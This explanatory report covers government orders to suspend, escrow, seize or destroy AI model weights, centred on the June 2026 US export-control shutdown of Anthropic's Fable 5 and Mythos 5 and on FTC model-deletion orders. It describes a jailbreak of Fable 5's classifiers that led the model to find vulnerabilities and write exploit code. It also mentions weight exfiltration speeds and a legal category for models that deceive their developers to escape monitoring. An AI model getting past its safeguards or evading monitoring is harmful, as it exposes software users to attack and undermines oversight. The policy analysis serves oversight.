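# Suspending, escrowing, seizing or destroying AI model weights by government order

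## What model weights are and what a government could order done with them

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small amount of software for using them. If such a model does serious harm, or a government fears that it will, the authorities can fine the company that built it. They can also act on the model itself by ordering the company to stop running it, placing the file with a third party, taking it into custody or having it destroyed. In June 2026, for example, a US order took offline two models from the American developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. US regulators have also for some years made companies delete models built from unlawfully obtained data. How much such an order can achieve depends on what weights are, how many copies exist and who holds them.

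### Weights, training and inference

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines a model weight as a number in the model that training adjusts and that affects how the model turns inputs into outputs (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Training starts with arbitrary values. The computer runs a piece of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Running the finished model on new input is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

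Training a model costs vastly more than using it once. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a trained model. Those prices are old, but the gap explains why the weights file matters so much. Whoever obtains it skips the data collection, the research and the months of computing. According to RAND, they still need hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. A trillion-parameter model requires a server with roughly a terabyte of fast memory, which is far more than a home computer has but easy enough for a company to rent.

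Most leading commercial models are hosted, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on servers it chooses, and customers send requests and receive answers over a network without ever holding the file. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The largest in July 2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, describes as free to download, retrain and run on one's own machines. Once thousands of people have saved a model's weights, no one can switch it off the way a developer can switch off a hosted model. NTIA, the telecommunications and information agency in the US Commerce Department, also mentions intermediate arrangements, such as giving weights to vetted researchers but not to the public, and releasing a model's components in stages.

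An order also has to specify whether it covers derivative models, which people make from an existing model. Further training adapts the weights to a new purpose, and it can be quick. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for running models, reported a 12-hour training run that raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. Compression stores each weight less precisely. For example, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, made by someone outside Moonshot, stores the same model at about two and a half bits per weight. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Distillation trains a new model to imitate a hosted one, using the hosted model's answers to a large number of queries. It doesn't require access to the original's weights, and the new model still works if the original is deleted.

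### Where the copies are

Even a hosted model is stored in many places at once. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, lists training, inference, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and the study of a model's inner workings as activities that need direct access to the weights. Each activity tends to have its own copy.

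The training cluster holds the newest weights, along with checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, the cluster also repeatedly sends updated weights to the inference servers that produce the next round of attempts. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a way to do this for a trillion-parameter model in 7.2 seconds, down from 53. Because such a system copies weights constantly, an auditor looking for unusual transfers would have to distinguish them from many routine ones.

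Serving customers creates still more copies of the weights. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, inference has to spread over rented chips, shared data centres and distant locations, and the same file then stays in service for millions of requests. Some of those locations belong to other companies. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sells access to models from many developers. AWS's *Data protection* page says that Amazon keeps a separate deployment account for each developer in every region where Bedrock operates, copies the developer's inference and training software into it after delivery, and gives the developer no access. A developer ordered to switch everything off would have to ask Amazon to do part of the job, so a regulator that addressed its order only to the developer might leave out a party it needed.

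A company may also have copies of the weights that it doesn't track. RAND lists backups, research teams' local copies, checkpoints left over from training, and copies that a researcher meant to be temporary, and warns that the security team may not know about them. RAND was concerned with theft, but untracked copies also mean that a company ordered to delete its weights could swear in good faith that it had deleted everything and be wrong. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many staff should have any access to the weights. Some would cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

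### The size of the file and the time it takes to copy

A model's file size is the number of parameters multiplied by the storage each one takes. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a link that carries 10 billion bits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, can transfer the model in a little over 13 minutes.

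Model files can take up less than one byte per parameter. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. At 2.5 bits per parameter, it would take up about 0.9 terabytes. The transfer times below assume that a link runs at full speed throughout.

| Link speed | One-terabyte model | Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) |
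|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 144 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 35 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2 hours 13 minutes | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 2 minutes |

The top row shows why Thiergart and colleagues propose, as one defence, keeping weights in an enclave with a limit on how fast data can leave. The limit would be built into the hardware and set so low that the whole file could not leave in any useful time. Larger transfers would require encrypted physical media. The defence assumes that the file is much bigger than the answers and results that legitimately cross the same boundary. RAND's experts also disagreed about this idea, with some calling it incredibly useful and others ineffective and ruinous to normal work. Limits built in advance can make a large transfer slow and conspicuous. Without them, a company could send a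 copy abroad between learning that an order was coming and receiving it.

### The possible orders

The orders open to a government run from limits on who may use a model to the destruction of every copy.

| Order | Effect on the capability | Can it be undone? | Who holds the file afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Some users or some uses lose it | Yes, almost at once | The developer and its cloud partners |
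| Suspend | Nobody within the order's terms can use it | Yes, by restarting the service | The developer and its cloud partners |
| Preserve | None; the developer may not alter or delete the weights | Yes, by lifting the order | Usually the developer |
| Escrow | Ends for the developer if it gives up every usable copy | Yes, once the release conditions hold | A third party has the file, or the keys to it |
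| Seize | Ends for the developer on the same condition; the government could run the model | Yes, by returning the file, unless forfeiture follows | The government |
| Destroy | Ends until someone retrains the model or finds a surviving copy | No | Nobody, if the order succeeds |

The restrictions listed in NTIA's *Policy Approaches* include bans on distributing weights widely, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and limits on access over a network. A restriction can quickly become a suspension. The June 2026 order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew the models from everyone (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

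The effect of a suspension order depends heavily on its wording. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and an order that used this definition would let the developer keep running the model for its own staff. That would be a large gap, since Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the most advanced models to come increasingly from automated research inside the company, more than from paying customers.

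A preservation order alone disrupts business less than a suspension, because the model can stay online. It comes later in the list because it controls the file, while restriction and suspension control only the file's use. Investigators of an incident will want the exact version that was running at the time, and without an order, a developer that updates its models every few weeks may discard it. A government that orders destruction early may therefore destroy evidence it needs.

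Withdrawal and recall, two terms from European product law, are among the milder orders. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text of the EU's AI Act, which defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing its further supply, and recalling it as getting it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. Neither definition requires the provider to give up its own copy of the weights, and a recall may send the weights back to the provider.

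When the police tow a car, the owner no longer has it, but when a government takes a copy of a model's weights, the developer loses the capability only if it also deletes all of its own copies. An escrow or seizure order intended to remove that capability must therefore also require deletion, which is just as hard to prove as under a deletion order alone. It also adds a new custodian, whose security has to be good enough. Holding the decryption keys in escrow avoids moving the file, though unencrypted copies on running servers would still have to be deleted. Seizure by itself is temporary, while forfeiture makes the government the permanent owner.

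Destroying a model's weights does not necessarily prevent its developer from rebuilding it. As RAND notes, anyone with the computing power, training data and algorithms can reproduce a model, and a developer that has lost the weights will often still have all three. It could then replace the weights in some months by paying for another training run. To prevent this, a government has to extend the order to the data and code, or forbid retraining.

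### What the law means by a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, did not change this definition. The definition's threshold is low, since a single death or a case of unlawful discrimination can meet it.

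Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, according to the law firm Freshfields. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of weights), and ten days for a death.

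California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute defines four kinds of incident. Two count only if they result in death or bodily injury. These are loss of control of a model, and unauthorised access to its weights or their modification or theft. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Such an incident could involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, for example, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers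 must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In Europe, a serious breach must be reported even if no one has been harmed, while in California the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone has died or been injured. Both definitions trigger only a report, so a regulator that wants the model stopped has to find the power to do so elsewhere.

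### Four tests for an order

The first thing to check about an order is which law allows this body to make it against this company, and who can review it. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. No American instrument written for AI gave anyone the power to halt a system already in operation. American officials who want to act quickly therefore have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export control.

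Compliance is harder to prove for weights than for most things that governments confiscate or ban. Someone outside the company must be able to tell that the model is no longer running, or that the copies are gone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that monitoring inference means monitoring every instance of it, and suggests that this may be possible only if the weights are confined to a few known sites from training onwards. Commercial hosting tends to spread weights across more sites, as the Bedrock example shows.

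Carrying out an order could cause the weights to leak into worse hands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. RAND was aware of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. An order that moves weights to a custodian with weaker defences than the developer's could turn a problem that was still contained into a leak that cannot be reversed.

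The last test is who decides that the model may run again, on what evidence and by what date. None of Perez's forty instruments fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. This omission matters most for the milder orders, whose main attraction is that a government can reverse them. Developers replace their models every few months, so a suspension with no terms for ending it can easily outlast the model's commercial life.

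## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. In response to the order, it switched them off for every customer, and they came back in stages over the next two and a half weeks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading model.

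### The release and the reported bypass

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. It went only to organisations in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme in which companies use the model to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and redirect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic had said repeatedly that the hacking skills of Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended heavily on the classifiers.

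Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a supplier of its computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

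Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to a *Washington Post* report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. It is therefore hard to know whether the jailbreak would have led to the same order against a company the government trusted.

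### From a telephone call to a global shutdown

On Friday 12 June, officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to take both models down, but the company left them up. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to act, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Some reports, including The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order, but in Axios's chronology that time ran out hours before the order was issued. Digital Today, citing Politico, describes a request for voluntary withdrawal within 24 hours.

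The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. as a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) shows that it required the company to obtain a licence before transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The order took effect at once, and because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

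The shutdown took less than five hours, but conditions were about as favourable as a government could hope for. The models were hosted, officials could prosecute the developer because it was an American company, and it chose to go further than the letter required. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists terms from the letter that restrict transfers of the models. These terms do not require Anthropic to hand over the weights, let anyone inspect them or delete any copy, and they allow American employees to run both models inside the company. The weights stayed where they were, and although customers could see that the service had stopped, that was no evidence about what was still running internally. The episode therefore tested a government's ability to stop public access to a cooperative company's model, which is the easiest part of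 the problem.

Suspending access to the models required work by other companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised business customers to search their software for anything that could still send requests to the two models, such as aliases, fallback settings and services run by other vendors. It also advised them to record when access ended and which model they used instead. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic restored access through its own services first and said access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible.

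### How a letter can impose an export licence

The order was based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item.

An export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the United States. The regulations also cover re-exports, from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A "deemed export" happens without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a French citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to France.

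BIS usually decides what needs a licence by publishing a list of controlled items. A Biden administration rule would have added the weights of advanced models to the list, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. BIS could still use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, effective immediately. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

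Lutnick cited two powers. The first, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by or diverted to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review finds it odd that Commerce used a rule about a few countries to restrict people of every foreign nationality. The government would probably answer that a user in a friendly country could pass on what the model produced or be a front for someone else. But Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible.

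The second power allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert said the department had never used it before (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered this at a hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that a letter of this kind did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

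A company that receives such a letter has few ways to contest it. It can apply for a licence, which the Departments of State, Defense and Energy then review, so the application gets more scrutiny than the original prohibition did. It can also negotiate, as Anthropic did. Suing is harder than usual because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company can still argue in court that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

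The department did not publish the letter, which made outside review harder still and left Anthropic's customers unable to read the document that had cost them the models. The text became public only on 16 June, when Bloomberg printed a copy it had obtained. A day earlier, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) could say only which regulations Commerce was "most likely" relying on.

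### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and security. It asks developers to voluntarily share their most capable models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. As Perez points out, the executive order gave the June directive no legal basis.

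The executive order did shape how officials judged Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites sources who said the government had made clear to the company that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new arrangement. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. After June, other developers had good reason to doubt that the scheme was voluntary. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's path.

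### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order's main legal weakness is that a hosted model's weights stay on the server when someone abroad uses the model. If someone in Paris types a question, a server in the United States runs the model and sends back the answer. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model.

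The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself, and giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a deemed export. A control on the weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers but not ordinary users, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein notes that some of those researchers might be needed to fix the problem.

A model's answers can also be exports, at least in theory. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 explained to someone abroad how to build one, the explanation might need a licence. But this would cover only a small fraction of what the model writes, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole without mentioning particular outputs. To justify a ban on all foreign use on this basis, Commerce would have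 to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers, which the two sides disagreed about.

Giving someone access to a model is a deemed export only if it "releases" technology, and Harvard Law Review argues that a conversation with a model does not. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A user of Fable 5 sees neither the weights nor the model's design. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

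Commerce's best reply is that if a competitor can copy a model's capability by collecting enough of its answers, a technique called distillation, access begins to look like a slow export of the model. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Against this argument, Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers can, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code and expressly excludes the finished program. The comparison is good, though it would weaken if distillation became much easier than reverse engineering.

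Congress has also acted as if existing law did not cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Rozenshtein writes that the House considered the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to software sold as an online service.

Other laws would have caused other difficulties. US sanctions on Russia already reach some cloud services, but the emergency-powers statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. The export regulations have an exception for software that is already widely available. A company could also raise the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera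 and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible but uncertain. On either view, the government's authority was strongest over the weights, but controlling them would not by itself have taken the models offline.

### The argument over the order

The administration's case begins with Anthropic's own warning that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for the public. If the classifiers failed, anyone with a Fable 5 account might get those skills, and a company that knew the product well had just reported a failure. A foreign intelligence service would not wait for engineers to agree on how serious the failure was before exploiting it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Anthropic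 refused, and officials reluctantly imposed export controls after other means had failed. He accused the company of putting sales of a consumer product ahead of safety, and said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic disputes both the refusal and the danger. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down. In both accounts, Anthropic kept the model online when officials asked the company to withdraw it. Security experts told the *Financial Times*, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that fixing this type of issue takes weeks, so a repair that afternoon was hardly possible. In practice,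 the government was asking for a withdrawal, which Anthropic refused until the letter came.

The published evidence on the danger favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic gave the exploit task from Amazon's report to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The government has not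 published that evaluation. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic argued more broadly, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a rule requiring a recall over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government did not apply such a rule to any other developer. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, which is a coherent reason for singling out Anthropic only if the jailbreak gave access to abilities that other models lacked. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

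Some critics of the order also thought Anthropic had behaved badly. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the White House needs to be able to take a model like Fable offline and deserves some deference in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have complied when asked. Mowshowitz also concludes that there was no real jailbreak, because the prompt amounted to "fix this code". This position seems reasonable on the public evidence. A pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic much less than the shutdown did and given both sides time to examine Amazon's report.

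Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the *Financial Times* that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, since it kept the models from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. The order's design supports her criticism, because the reported bypass affected Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted organisations that were using it to repair software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred security and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that foreign buyers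 who fear another shutdown may switch to other countries' models even if those are worse.

### How the models came back

Nobody outside the talks knew what would end the suspension. One official told the *Financial Times* that patching the jailbreak could be enough. Another told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic could meet only the first condition itself. The members of Congress who wrote on 18 June asked for the criteria, the timeline and who would decide. By comparison, an aviation regulator normally specifies the repair that will let a grounded aircraft fly again.

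| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from all users | Withdrawn from all users |
| 26 June | Still restricted | Cleared for approved US organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back in public use | In use at approved US organisations, with talks continuing on wider access |

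On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list of approved users covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first because the government could choose who used it. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so its return depended on the classifiers.

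Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary programming. This result covers only one technique, and Anthropic still says that others will turn up.

The other conditions concerned Anthropic's future conduct. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for future models as well as Mythos and Fable. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

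Anthropic also publicly promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards and some of its computing power. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft criteria are how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would at least have clarified what the two sides disagreed about in June. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work.

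### The lawsuit and what followed

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, the litigation software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate it, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion argued that access to a hosted model is not a release of technology. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on that argument. Judges often dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, but they can let it continue if the government remains free to issue the order again. Lutnick had expressly kept that option.

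The government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. In late June, after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, the company limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the administration's request. It released the model generally on 9 July. Perez attributes the delay to voluntary agreements between OpenAI and the government.

Kessler told Congress in July that more rules on the release of leading models were likely. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that month, but Congress had enacted no such law by October, when Perez was writing. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States also lacks a standard way to evaluate a reported danger and proportionate remedies for it, and so resorts to emergency export controls and private pressure.

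## Orders to delete models built from unlawfully obtained data

The June 2026 order stopped customers from using two models but left the weights with Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has gone further with much smaller models. Since 2019 it has ordered around ten companies to destroy models, mostly because the companies had obtained or kept the training data unlawfully. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement or model deletion. The FTC developed it to take away the profit from privacy violations. This makes it an awkward precedent for a regulator responding to an incident, because a model can do great harm even if its training data was lawfully obtained and kept.

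### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, ran a Facebook app that collected the profiles of its users and their friends, more than 50 million people. The company promised not to collect identifiable information, but the app recorded each person's Facebook ID. The company used the data to build psychological profiles of voters. In November 2019 the FTC ordered it to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from it. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) identifies this as the first such order.

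The FTC included the algorithms because a trained model keeps working after its training data is deleted. Earlier in 2019, the agency had settled with Google over children's data on YouTube, but that settlement did not cover the models. Rohit Chopra, a commissioner who dissented, pointed out that a fine would not remove the value that YouTube's prediction algorithm had gained from the data. Deleting the original files also does not always delete the information in them, because a model can reproduce text it was trained on. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text, word for word, from OpenAI's ChatGPT.

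### Everalbum and Rite Aid

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever, which grouped users' pictures by the faces in them. The company used the photos to develop its own face-recognition technology, which it also supplied to businesses. The FTC said that most users could not turn off the face grouping, and that Everalbum kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts even though it had promised to delete them.

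Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, bought face-recognition technology from two vendors and used it to spot customers it had previously suspected of shoplifting. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. They also called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched to a picture of someone described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In its December 2023 complaint, the FTC accused the company of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent such harm, including testing the system's accuracy before using it.

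| | Everalbum (final order May 2021) | Rite Aid (final order February 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Data to delete | Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts; face embeddings (strings of numbers describing a face) made without consent | Photos and videos of consumers collected in connection with the face-recognition system |
| Models to delete | Any developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever users | Any derived wholly or partly from those photos and videos |
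| Deadline | 30 days for photos and videos, 90 days for embeddings and models | 45 days |
| Limit on later use | Users' express consent before using their biometric information for face recognition | No face recognition for surveillance for five years |
| Proof of deletion | Statements sworn under penalty of perjury | Written confirmation to the FTC |
| Other holders of the data | Not covered | Rite Aid must instruct them to delete it too |

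The Everalbum terms come from the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*. HIPAA Journal reports Rite Aid's 45-day deadline, and Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC's Rite Aid settlement* describes the five-year ban and the written confirmation.

Everalbum could keep a face embedding if the user consented within the 90 days, but it had to delete any model it had developed with Ever users' biometric information, whether or not those users had consented. The FTC may have required this because removing one person's embedding from a database is far easier than removing the effect of one person's photos from a trained model.

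The order let Everalbum keep anything that a court, a government agency or another law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. The company had to describe what it was keeping and why. Once the duty to preserve the material ended, Everalbum had 30 days to delete it and swear another statement. An order made after an AI incident would need a similar exception for investigators. Under the Everalbum order, the FTC could also demand further reports and records, interview willing employees and pose as a customer, though none of these powers would reliably reveal a copy that someone had kept.

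The order did not stop Everalbum from training new face-recognition models on photos of people who had agreed. The company had already closed its Ever app in August 2020, blaming competition from Apple and Google, but the business was still operating under the name Paravision when the order became final, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021).

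The Rite Aid case is closer to an AI incident, because the FTC objected to what the system had done to people in shops. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* describes the charge as unfair practices, and the complaint did not allege that Rite Aid had collected the photos illegally. But the deletion clause was still based on data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) points out that it covered models derived from the shop photos, which might not include the vendors' model that had produced the false matches. Rite Aid did not develop models itself, so it may have had none to delete. It was the five-year ban that changed what happened in its stores, and because the ban restricted use, it was much closer to a suspension than to destruction.

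### The other orders, and a change of mood in 2026

The FTC used almost the same wording against Edmodo, an education platform, and WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app collected information from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. In 2023 it accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting hundreds of employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. Ring had to delete models developed from its review of old recordings unless this was "technically infeasible". A developer of a large model would probably seek the same exception.

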